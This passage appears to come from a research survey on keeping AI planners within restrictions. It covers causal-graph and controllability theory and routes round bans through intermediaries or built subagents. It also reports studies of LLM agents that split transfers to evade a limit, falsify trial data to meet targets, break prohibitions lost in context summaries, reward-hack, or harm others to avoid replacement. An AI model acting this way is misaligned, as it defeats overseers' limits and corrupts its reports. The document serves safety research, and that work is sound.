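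Repeated patching had a similar outcome in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), which simulates how societies close loopholes in their rules. In five environments, training continued for 100 rounds instead of 10. The best scores levelled off early, but new loopholes kept accumulating until the end. Many patches addressed the visible form of an exploit rather than its mechanism. In the environments about drug patents and credit cards, later strategies complied with the wording of the patches but used the same mechanism.

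Both experiments trained a model against the patched rules for a long time, so the model had far more chances to find a gap in them than a planner that reads a ban once and then acts.

### When deleting actions blocks a result

Deleting some of a planner's actions blocks a result in every model that fits the causal graph if and only if the graph has no directed path from any remaining action to that result.

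The reasons are the same as for the path test for an instrumental control incentive. The planner can't affect Z unless there is a path to Z. If there is one, the planner can set Z as it likes in at least one model with this graph, although in its actual situation the path may be weak or two paths may cancel out.

Suppose a firm can't repair its building, and its planner has three actions:

- payment → inspector's opinion
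- press releases → newspapers → inspector's opinion
- new lobby → tenants' mood

Deleting the payment still leaves the path through the newspapers. Deleting the press releases as well blocks the result completely, because the lobby affects only the tenants.

Suppose the diagram has one more arrow, tenants' mood → newspapers, because happy tenants praise the building to reporters. Deleting the payment and the press releases is then no longer enough, since the planner can build the lobby and wait for the newspapers to write about it. The designers would also have to delete the lobby and anything else that pleases the tenants.

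The designers might do better to cut an arrow than to delete more actions, because both remaining routes would be blocked if the inspector stopped reading the newspapers. Menger's theorem, a standard result about graphs, gives the general rule. When every route passes through at least one intermediate variable, the smallest number of these variables the designers must isolate equals the largest number of routes that share none of them. Here that number is one, but it would be two if the tenants also spoke to the inspector directly.

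The condition is strict, and in the original permit example it would rule out the repair too. It also works only if the graph is complete; in the example, one overlooked arrow undid the protection.

*Probabilistic Structural Controllability in Causal Bayesian Networks* (Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos, 2015) addresses the reverse problem. It presents an algorithm that uses the graph to find a set of variables sufficient for an agent to steer a result. Forbidding only those variables may not stop a planner from steering it. In the chain A → B → target, setting B is enough to control the target, but a planner that may not touch B can still do so by setting A.

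What the planner can observe also matters. Fixing a variable at one value can do worse than leaving it alone, as in the bandit problem with the hidden coin flip. But an agent that can observe the variable's causes and choose its value to suit them can do at least as well as it would by not intervening. To know what a permitted action can achieve, designers therefore have to consider every rule the planner might use to choose the variable's value, as well as every fixed value.

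### How few inputs can steer a whole system

A path shows that a planner can influence a variable. Control theory asks for more, namely whether an outside controller can bring every variable in a system to any chosen value. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, apply this to networks with linear dynamics:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x lists the values of the N variables, A records how strongly each affects the others, u is the controller's input, and B records which variables the input reaches. The system is controllable if a suitable input can take it from any state to any other in finite time. This is possible if and only if the matrix

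C = (B, AB, A²B, …, Aᴺ⁻¹B)

has rank N, meaning that N of its columns are independent.

Consider the chain x₁ → x₂ → x₃, with an input to x₁ alone. Let b be the strength of the input, and let a and c be the strengths of the two arrows. Then

- B = (b, 0, 0)
- AB = (0, ab, 0)
- A²B = (0, 0, abc)

Each column has its only non-zero entry in a different row, so the three columns are independent. The rank is therefore 3, and the system is controllable. With the input at x₂ instead, the columns are (0, b, 0), (0, 0, bc) and (0, 0, 0). The rank is then 2, because the controller cannot affect x₁.

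A discrete-time version shows what this control looks like. Every variable starts at 0. At each step, x₁ grows by the input, x₂ grows by the previous value of x₁, and x₃ grows by the previous value of x₂.

| Step | Input | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After three steps, the only lasting change is to x₃, the variable furthest from the input. If x₁ is newspaper coverage, x₂ is public mood and x₃ is an official's opinion, a planner that may act only on newspaper coverage can change the official's opinion and return coverage and public mood to where they started.

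Liu and colleagues also work without the exact strengths of the links. A network is structurally controllable if some choice of non-zero strengths makes it controllable, in which case almost every choice does. Their method finds the smallest number of "driver" variables that need separate inputs. A chain needs only one, while a star, in which one variable affects several others, needs more because a single input moves all the outer variables in fixed proportion.

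"Controllability of complex networks" (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2011) reports that controlling a gene regulatory network typically requires separate inputs to about 80% of its variables, while several social networks need very few. A 77-member network from a manufacturing organisation needs only one input, and a mobile-phone network of 36,595 people needs inputs to about 20% of its members. These figures are for controlling every variable at once, so a high figure is less reassuring than it looks. To change one opinion, a planner needs only a causal path to it from a variable it is allowed to intervene on.

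Even the high figures depend on Liu and colleagues' assumption that a variable keeps its value unless something pushes it, as Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) point out in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*. Most real quantities drift back to a baseline by themselves. If each variable returns at its own rate, a single input signal can control the whole network, provided that every variable is downstream of a point where the signal enters. Take a star in which x₁ affects x₂ and x₃ with strengths a and b, the input to x₁ has strength 1, and x₂ and x₃ return to zero at rates p₂ and p₃. The determinant of C is ab(p₂ − p₃), so one input controls all three variables unless the two rates are equal.

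Cowan and colleagues do not conclude that real networks are easy to control. A controllable system may need an input too large for anyone to supply, and they think engineers should ask whether a system is "almost uncontrollable". Reaching a state is also easier than staying there, because a controller can hold only as many quantities at chosen values as it has independent inputs. A planner with one input might sway ten officials in turn but be unable to keep them all swayed.

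### Why linear results carry over only partly

Opinions, markets and courts don't respond linearly. Doubling a bribe doesn't double its effect, and a small change near a tipping point can have more effect than a large one elsewhere. Near a given state, a linear model often approximates such a system well, so Liu and colleagues expect their results to give a sufficient condition for controlling most nonlinear systems. The approximation gives little information about the effects of large changes.

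*Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks* (Jiang and Lai, 2019) compared linear and nonlinear control in networks of plants and pollinators and in a yeast gene network. It measured how well controlling each single species or gene could restore a collapsed system, and how often that species or gene would be a driver under linear theory. The two measures gave opposite rankings. Well-connected species were usually the best for recovery, but poorly connected ones were more likely to be linear drivers. Some genes that could not restore the network had more than an 80% chance of being linear drivers.

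Gates and Rocha (2016) likewise found in *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics* that methods based on the graph alone can overestimate or underestimate how many variables are needed to control models of cell biology, and can pick the wrong variables.

A nonlinear system can be controlled through few inputs. In *The basis of easy controllability in Boolean networks*, Borriello and Daniels (2021) studied 49 models of biological networks in which each variable is either on or off. The average number of variables that a controller must force to bring a network to a chosen stable pattern grew only logarithmically with the number of stable patterns.

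The path condition still holds in a nonlinear system, because the planner can't affect a variable that has no path from any permitted action. The ranking does not carry over, so a designer can't tell from the graph which of the remaining actions are powerful enough to worry about.

### Acting through another person or a market

Other people's decisions are also variables, and causal paths can run through them. Suppose the firm's planner may not bribe anyone but may hire a consultant who charges 2 if the inspector approves and nothing otherwise. The consultant has the same four options as the firm and pays for any they use.

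| What the consultant does | Expected fee | Cost | Consultant's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the fault | 1.8 | 3 | −1.2 |
| Bribes the inspector | 1.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Runs a press campaign | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Does nothing | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

If hired, the consultant pays the bribe. The firm then expects 0.95 × (10 − 2) = 7.6, more than the 7 it would get from its own press campaign, so the planner hires the consultant.

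A rule against ordering a bribe would not apply, because nobody ordered one. The planner might know only that this consultant obtains permits 95% of the time. A constitutive norm that counts a paid contractor's acts as the firm's own could help, but the planner would then need to find out what its contractors do. A cap or a penalty on changes in the opinion doesn't require that information. Hiring the consultant raises the chance of approval by 0.75, as the bribe does, so either limit applies equally to both.

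A market makes it harder still to assign responsibility. If the firm sold contracts that pay 2 when the inspector approves, anyone who held one would have the same reason as the consultant to pay a bribe. The firm would not have instructed anyone, and it wouldn't know who would act. A rule about contractors would not cover this, but the graph would still contain the path from the sale of the contracts through the holders' decisions to the opinion.

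### Building a second agent

A planner may also be able to build its own delegate. Armstrong argues in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that doing so can defeat penalties such as attainable utility, which measure impact by what the planner itself could do.

In one grid world, a robot earns its reward when any robot presses a blue button. It also faces a penalty based on how quickly it could get a red button pressed. The short corridor to the blue button passes near the red one, so if the penalty counts gains in this ability relative to a world where the robot never acted, the robot has to take a long detour. It can avoid both the detour and the penalty by building a second robot and sending that one down the short corridor.

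Suppose, for illustration, that the first robot starts eight steps from the red button and the discount factor is 0.9. Its ability to press the button is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Walking to within one step would raise this to 0.9, and the robot would incur a penalty on the 0.47 increase. If the second robot stands there instead, the first robot's ability stays at 0.43, as long as it can't order the second robot to press the button. To escape the penalty, a planner therefore has to give up some control over the agent it builds.

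The stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, is even easier to get around. The first robot programs the second to stand idle for two turns and then pursue the blue button by any means. During those two turns the first robot could still reach the red button as quickly as before, so switching on the second robot incurs no penalty. From then on the first robot does nothing, which is the same as the baseline, so its penalty stays at zero whatever the second robot does.

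The result depends on which changes the designers penalise.

| Penalised change in the planner's own ability | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | defeated | mostly defeated |
| Losses | defeated | holds |

A planner can also keep its measured ability low without the second agent, by restricting its own future actions. If Armstrong's robot first made itself unable to turn while walking, it could go straight past the red button without becoming any more able to press it.

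Turner, one of the inventors of attainable utility, replied with a revised penalty that replaces the auxiliary goals with the planner's own goal and counts only gains in its ability to pursue that goal. This removes many loopholes, because a planner can't become better at its goal while appearing no better at it. But Armstrong pointed out that the penalty still vanished whenever the planner did nothing, and that a planner could time its construction of a second agent so that no single step seemed to increase its ability. Turner accepted that this problem remained, but not that it proved impact penalties must fail. Critics added that the revised penalty no longer discourages breaking vases, since it measures only the planner's power.

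In another exchange, a commenter asked who is to blame if Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. People answer with complicated rules about age and supervision, and the commenter suspected that an impact measure would need something similar to tell a planner's creations from independent people. Turner thought responsibility was a distraction. Armstrong's boulder example partly supports Turner, because a planner that sets a boulder rolling towards the blue button has used the same trick, and nobody would think of the boulder as an agent.

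A simpler defence for a named protected variable is to penalise any difference between its value and the value it would have had if the planner had never acted. This penalty covers every change the planner causes, whether through a boulder, a robot or a consultant. It avoids Armstrong's construction because it doesn't refer to the planner's abilities, but it requires the planner to predict what anything it creates will do.

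### Language-model agents that split a transfer

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026), language models handled requests to move money in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and explicitly forbade splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. Each model received the same requests in three conditions. In the first, it could only reply in text. In the other two, it had a transfer tool, and the bank let forbidden transfers go through in one and blocked them in the other.

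One request was for a $2,000 transfer, described as an internal correction. Without the tool, the model refused because the amount exceeded the limit. With the tool and no blocking, it made two $1,000 transfers that were each within the limit but together broke the rule against splitting.

The table shows how often each model, when it had the tool, made or attempted a forbidden transfer.

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B |
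|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Needs arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Presented as an emergency | 12% | 18% |

In text, Llama never advised breaking the rules, while Mistral did so in up to 18% of cases, depending on the kind of request. These rates combine split transfers with direct attempts to exceed the limit, so they don't measure how common substitution was. Llama committed far fewer violations in emergencies than on plain requests, while Mistral committed more.

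Yu and colleagues also report that, for requests that needed arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when the bank blocked such transfers, but completed one in only 41% when the bank didn't block them. They conclude that blocking hid about half of the model's unsafe intentions. This conclusion is hard to accept because the lower figure comes from the condition without blocking. Both models, Llama and Mistral 7B, were also old by 2026, and Mistral 7B is small.

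A blocked agent may repeat the same action instead of looking for a substitute. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests a guardrail that checks each of an agent's tool calls against formal rules. After a refusal without an explanation, agents often tried the same call again. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions. This fits Yudkowsky's first precondition, since a model that searches poorly has little chance of finding the nearest unblocked strategy. When the guardrail explained what was missing, blocked calls across all models fell from 983 to 719, and the share of refused actions that agents later completed properly, for instance by getting a customer's confirmation first, rose from 5.5% to 9.1%.

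Training that rewards results seems to make a planner better at finding permitted routes to forbidden results. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models on identical tasks and finds that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, exploited flaws in the tasks substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3.

### Breaking rules to meet a target

The most detailed evidence on goal pressure comes from ODCV-Bench, which Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. It has 40 scenarios in which an agent works on a simulated computer system, with rules to follow and a performance target to meet. Some of the systems have deliberate gaps, such as a check that confirms a safety log exists but not that its contents are true.

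In one scenario, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and may invite only those who qualify. It is told to invite 50 of the 55 patients, but only 30 have a laboratory result at or below the limit of 10.0. The other 25 have a result of 10.5. One model decided that these 25 results were probably typing errors, replaced them with lower ones and recorded the change as a data correction. The screening program would then have accepted every patient. The agent changed the variable that the screening rule depends on, without changing the rule itself.

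Each scenario has two versions: one whose instructions require the target outcome, and one whose instructions only mention that it matters. Four language models scored each run from 0 to 5, where 3 or more meant an intentional violation, and no model scored its own runs. The updated benchmark covers 12 models, most of them from 2026, and the table shows five of them.

| Model | All runs | Target demanded | Target only mentioned |
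|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.2% | 45.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 69.2% | 56.4% |

Across all 12 models, 50 pairs of runs had a violation only in the run whose instructions demanded the outcome, and 30 had one only in the run whose instructions merely mentioned it. Models can therefore commit violations without being ordered to succeed. Seven of the eleven models that committed violations later judged at least 82% of their own to be unethical, so ignorance of the rules is not the usual explanation.

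Small changes in the setting led to large differences in violation rates. In two scenarios, agents had to check experimental data against a statistical threshold and write a report. Agents preparing a journal submission falsified results in 66.7% of runs, while agents preparing a grant renewal committed violations in 4.5%. Newer models were not reliably better than their predecessors. Rates rose in four of nine model families and fell in five, though many of the changes were within sampling error. The clearest increases were in Grok, from 40.0% to 62.8%, and GPT, from 6.3% to 21.2%.

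Li and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test rather than an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. The scenarios are artificial, and no person checked the judges' scores. Claude Opus 4.7 had no failures, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9% in such scenarios.

Xu and Wu (2026) got a very different result with a slightly newer model. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, they gave two versions of GPT-5.6 a set of 14 office tasks, such as coding invoices and processing refunds. Each task had a target of 100% completion that the rules made impossible, and a forbidden tool that could complete the last item. Neither version used the forbidden tool in 840 runs.

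That is good evidence that these models obey a clear ban on a named tool. It is weaker evidence that they resist temptation, because there were only 30 runs in which the agent learned that the tool would count towards its target before it had set the last item aside. None of those runs had a violation, but the true violation rate could still be as high as 9.5%. The difference between these tasks and those in ODCV-Bench also matters for substitution. Xu and Wu's agents had one forbidden route, which was labelled, while the agent in the clinical trial had to recognise for itself that editing a patient's record was another way of inviting somebody who didn't qualify.

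## Whether a restriction carries over to new situations

The agents that split transfers or edited patients' records were trying to meet a target, but a restriction can also stop working when the planner isn't trying to get round it. The planner may come to describe the world in new terms and no longer recognise the protected variable. Its causal graph may lack the path from an action to that variable. Or the rule may no longer be part of the information the planner uses to choose its actions.

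### When the planner's concepts change

Designers write a restriction in terms of the variables the planner has at the time. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines what happens to a goal when an agent replaces its model of the world. Suppose an agent that models the world with classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms, in which case the goal no longer refers to anything. A restriction defined on the old model has the same problem.

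As a remedy, de Blanc tried translating between the agent's old and new models. The translation gives each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one, and the agent uses that distribution to value the new state. A second translation runs the other way, and the agent chooses the pair so that each model, once translated, makes nearly the same predictions as the other. In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, and then learns that there are five. The best translation matched the ends with the ends and split the middle position about evenly between the two old inner positions. The goal survived because the new right end matched the old one. A rule against standing in the third of the four positions would have become less precise, with the fourth of the five positions forbidden and the middle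 one about half forbidden.

The new concepts are often finer versions of the old ones. A planner that has studied inspectors may replace "the inspector's opinion" with the inspector's confidence in the foundations, trust in the firm, fear of blame and wish to get home early. The theory of causal abstraction describes when the coarse and fine models agree. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), a function τ maps each fine state to a coarse one and determines which fine interventions correspond to which coarse ones. For the models to agree, intervening in the fine model and then applying τ must give the same result as applying τ first and then making the corresponding coarse intervention.

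This works only if all fine values that share a coarse value have the same downstream effects. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) calls this the abstract invariance condition. Total cholesterol fails it, because one kind of cholesterol raises the rate of heart disease and another lowers it. In the paper's main example, an insurance claim succeeds with probability 0.9 under one cheap plan and 0.1 under another, so "choose a cheap plan" has no definite effect. The paper treats the coarse intervention as a random draw from the fine ones, but the odds of the draw depend on the situation. From the paper's figures, claims on cheap plans succeed 74% of the time with an insurer that mostly sells the better cheap plan and 26% with one that mostly sells the worse.

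When the condition fails, an effect restriction on the coarse variable does not cover every change that matters. Suppose that the inspector's opinion is a score from 0 to 10, that 5 or more counts as favourable, and that the designers have forbidden any change between favourable and unfavourable in either direction. A planner that uses the scores may still raise a 5 to a 9. If the opinion affects only the permit, the firm gains nothing from this. But if an inspector with a score of 9 also waives next year's visit, the firm benefits from changing the inspector's opinion even though the protected variable has not changed.

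Action restrictions have a different gap, because many fine interventions have no coarse counterpart. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) repeats an example in which a modeller sorts voters into three groups. Fixing one person's vote doesn't fix their group's total, so it isn't an intervention on that total. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) allows only fine interventions that have a coarse counterpart. That is reasonable for a modeller, but a planner can still approach voters one at a time, and a rule against setting a group's total wouldn't cover that. The designers have to specify which real actions count as interventions on the coarse variable. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the finding that abstraction can turn a model that predicts interventions correctly into one that doesn't.

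All of this assumes that the planner's old variable is a function of its new ones. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when such a function must exist. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. The observations are independent once the value of either agent's variable is known. Alice's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses, if and only if each observation alone determines Alice's. The temperature of a gas meets these conditions, since any part of the gas is enough to determine it and distant parts are independent once it is known. Approximate versions of the result also hold.

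An inspector's opinion nearly qualifies if it shows equally in a written report and in remarks to a colleague. Whether the opinion is well founded is a poorer candidate, because it can't be determined from either. Unfortunately, under the doctrine of double effect, whether the opinion was well founded is what distinguished the repair from the bribe.

### One missing arrow

Even a planner that recognises the protected variable may be wrong about what affects it. In the permit example, suppose that the press campaign also attracts tenants worth 6 to the firm, and that the planner may not randomise or change the probability of a favourable opinion by more than 0.35. Suppose also that its causal graph lacks the arrow from the newspapers to the inspector's opinion.

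| Press campaign | With the arrow | Without the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a favourable opinion | 0.85 | 0.2 |
| Change from doing nothing | 0.65 | 0 |
| Expected utility | 8.5 − 1.5 + 6 = 13 | 2 − 1.5 + 6 = 6.5 |
| Within the cap of 0.35 | no | yes |

With the correct graph, the planner again does nothing. Without the arrow, it runs the campaign for the sake of the tenants and predicts no effect on the inspector. The true effect is nearly twice what the cap allows. A penalty would fail in the same way, since any weight multiplied by a predicted change of zero is zero.

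The planner expects 20% of campaigns to be followed by a permit, but 85% are, so designers who compare its predictions with the outcomes would soon notice the error. They would be less likely to notice it if the protected variable were unrelated to anything the firm tracks.

### What an adaptable planner has to know

Capable planners should make fewer such errors, and a theorem supports this. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes a decision, possibly after observing some variables, and receives a utility. The environment can change through "local interventions", each of which alters a variable's value without regard to the other variables, for instance by fixing, shifting or reversing it. These interventions can also be mixed at random. The agent is told what has changed and must choose well without further training.

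They prove that, in almost all environments, the best policies under all these changes are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the agent's utility. If the agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible by at most δ, the reconstruction is approximate. The graph may then lack weak arrows, and for small δ the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ.

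An example from Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, shows how choices can reveal probabilities. An agent effectively guesses whether Y is 0 or 1, and a correct guess earns 1. Somebody fixes another variable, X, at 0, and the agent guesses 0. To find out how probable it thinks 0 is, an observer mixes in a second change:

1. With probability q, X is fixed at 0. Otherwise, Y is forced to 1.
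2. The observer lowers q from 1 until the agent switches its guess to 1, which happens at q = 5/7.
3. At the switch both guesses must be equally good, so q · P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) = 1/2, which gives a probability of 0.7.

Repeating this with X fixed at 1 gives a probability of 0.1. The two results differ, so the observer has learned from the agent's guesses alone that X affects Y.

The 2024 theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the utility through the environment, such as a forecast or a diagnosis, so it doesn't cover a planner that can change an inspector's opinion. Ceriscioli and Mohan removed this limit in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), which also covers several agents and some problems with many steps. The algorithm in their shorter paper takes as given which variables the decision affects directly and doesn't recover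 how those variables respond.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that can pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, n the number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ its greatest rate of failure relative to the best possible agent. An observer can work out P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

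√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a perfect agent with n = 51, the error is at most 0.1 when P is 0.5. When P is 0.01, the error is at most 0.02, which is twice the probability itself, so such an agent could treat a one-in-a-hundred side effect as impossible. For agents that pursue only immediate results, the theorem gives no guarantee, and Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect one may reveal nothing about these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the environment or choose partly at random.

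These theorems make the missing arrow in the permit example less likely in a planner that adapts well. If newspapers affect the permit, a planner whose causal model omits this effect will choose badly in some changed situation, such as a newspaper strike. But the 2024 guarantee covers only variables that affect the planner's utility. If a user's bedtime doesn't affect clicks, a recommender that maximizes clicks can adapt perfectly without any information about bedtimes. An effect restriction is most useful for such variables, because the planner has no other reason to protect them.

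Knowing the paths also does not make a planner respect a restriction on them. The unrestricted planner in the permit example has a perfect causal model and still bribes the inspector. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find a good policy for any utility function over the model's variables, whether or not that function penalizes manipulating inspectors.

The theorems do offer a possible source of the causal model that caps, penalties and means restrictions all need. Richens and Everitt suggest designers could extract it from a capable agent, even in fields people don't yet understand. The designers would still have to observe the agent's choices under a great many changes, and the extracted model would have the same gaps as the agent's knowledge.

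### Rules that drop out during a task

A language-model agent's restrictions are usually written in its instructions. When a long task fills the model's context window, the surrounding software may replace the history with a summary of progress, which can be coherent even if it omits the restrictions.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would violate prohibitions while doing ordinary work in a simulated environment. The agents received no malicious instructions and always had a permitted way to proceed. The experiment independently varied whether the task was urgent, whether a mid-task summary left out the prohibitions, and whether a forbidden tool became available. A violation had to have a real effect in the simulation, so merely considering a forbidden action did not count. Five models each attempted six kinds of task five times under each of the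 eight combinations, for 1,200 runs.

| | No forbidden tool | Forbidden tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions kept | 0% | 9.3% |
| Prohibitions left out | 0% | 55.0% |

Urgency mattered less. In runs with the tool and without the prohibitions, it raised the violation rate from 49.3% to 60.7%.

Ying and colleagues then tested ten new kinds of task, including refunds, purchasing and account security, all with urgency, a forbidden tool and no prohibitions in the summary. Agents committed violations in 62% of 250 runs. The rate was 30% for hy4-preview, 62% for gpt-5.6-luna and 92% for minimax-m2.7. Agents committed no violations in 250 paired runs with the same tasks, models, tools and urgency but the original instructions still in view.

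In a further test on four of these tasks, agents committed violations in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the prohibitions but in none of 100 runs when it kept them, so summarising was not itself the problem. In one task, the agent had to prepare a plan for restoring an older version of some software without carrying it out, and to wait for the person in charge if a check failed. When the summary mentioned only the objective, the failed check and the availability of a direct rollback, every model changed the live system in every run.

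The experimenters deliberately omitted rules from the summaries, so the 62% is the rate once a rule is missing and doesn't measure how often real summaries lose rules. The paper's description of these agents as out of control is also a little harsh, since an employee who had never heard of the rule might have done the same. The large differences between models suggest that caution can partly make up for a lost rule. In a content-moderation task, hy4-preview asked for approval before suspending five accounts, while deepseek-v4-flash, with the same summary, suspended them. Keeping the rule in view is not always enough either, given the 9.3% in the first experiment.

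In the first column of the table, where the forbidden tool did not exist, losing the prohibition did no harm in 300 runs, which is encouraging for action restrictions. An agent can't forget a limit built into its tools, but it can still use any substitute the remaining tools allow. For limits that must be stated in words, Ying and colleagues recommend storing authorisations and prohibitions separately from the history, so that no summary can shorten them.

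### Learning restrictions from examples

Designers can let the planner infer a restriction from the behaviour of someone who already obeys it, instead of stating it explicitly. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the learner usually starts with a known reward function and searches for constraints that would explain why an expert passed up higher-reward actions. One common version chooses the constraints that make the expert's behaviour most probable.

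The permit example shows what such a learner can find out. Suppose we add a fifth action, hiring the inspector's former boss as an adviser, and the expert always takes the best permitted action. In a second city, a repair wins approval with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9.

| Action | Expected utility, first city | Expected utility, second city |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the fault | 6 | 4 |
| Bribe the inspector | 8.5 | 8.5 |
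| Run a press campaign | 7 | 7 |
| Hire the former boss | 5 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 2 | 2 |

The expert repairs the building in the first city, so the bribe and the campaign must be off limits. This choice doesn't show whether hiring the former boss is also banned, because an expert who was free to hire the boss would still have preferred the repair. A planner that learned only from the first city would therefore hire the boss in the second. If the expert repairs the building in the second city as well, the planner can infer that hiring the boss is banned too. It still could not detect a ban on any action worth less than 4.

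The expert's behaviour also fits more than one kind of restriction. Choosing the repair in the first city is consistent with an absolute ban on bribes, but also with a dislike of bribes that lowers the bribe's value to the expert by 5, from 8.5 to 3.5. If the permit were worth 100, the repair would be worth 90 − 3 = 87 and the bribe 95 − 1 = 94, or 89 after subtracting the dislike. A planner that had learned the dislike would then pay the bribe, whereas one that had learned the ban would not.

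Reward learning faces a similar ambiguity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, under the usual assumptions, demonstrations in one environment only partly determine the reward, but demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can be enough. Its algorithms choose the environments in which to ask for demonstrations, with guarantees on how many they need. In the permit example, however, even two cities leave some bans undetected. Designers could still apply the idea by asking for demonstrations in places where the honest action earns little reward.

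*ILCL* (2025) tests whether learned constraints transfer to new environments. It infers rules about the order of events, written in temporal logic. In newly generated environments, it then trains new policies under those rules and compares them with policies based on two earlier methods that learn constraints on single states and actions. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) addresses the problem that learners usually have no examples of violations, which would be dangerous to collect. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) addresses experts who pursue several objectives at once, which makes it harder to tell a constraint from a preference.

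### Rules with reasons

Language models can learn from explanations as well as examples, and explanations can resolve ambiguities in the examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on different documents, then on identical conversations that expressed preferences among cheeses. The first copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second copy's attributed them to pro-American values. The first copy then preferred cheaper items in unrelated fields such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

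The same researchers compared three documents containing the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third instead added more detailed subrules to match the second's length. They trained two Qwen models on each document and then put them in situations where an agent could do harm to avoid being replaced. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour and made the models less likely to reinterpret their own rules to justify harm. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* gives the example of a model that treats its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule is meant to prevent.

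| Model | Rules alone | With more subrules | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

The figures measure how often this reinterpretation happens. The reinterpretation resembles the problem of changing concepts, because the rule's wording stays the same while the model applies it to something its designers never meant. A reason for the rule presumably helps by excluding some readings that the wording allows.

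Training experiments on Anthropic's Claude models support the same conclusion. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI passing up a temptation much like the ones in their tests. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the responses also explained the ethical reasons. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas, reduced misbehaviour equally well, and the resulting model also behaved better on a broader assessment. This is good evidence that the reasons carried over, since giving advice is quite unlike resisting a temptation.

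Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found more limited generalization. Their models, which assigned ships to trade routes, were trained on documents about a charter with seven rules and then on demonstrations of only five. The models followed those five almost perfectly, but the documents raised compliance with the other two only from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gains were even smaller when the documents described the two rules without showing anyone follow them.

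In another experiment, a model trained on the charter documents and then only on examples where the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced compliance to 13%. When asked, the model trained on this altered set still stated the charter's rules correctly and endorsed them about as readily as the first model did.
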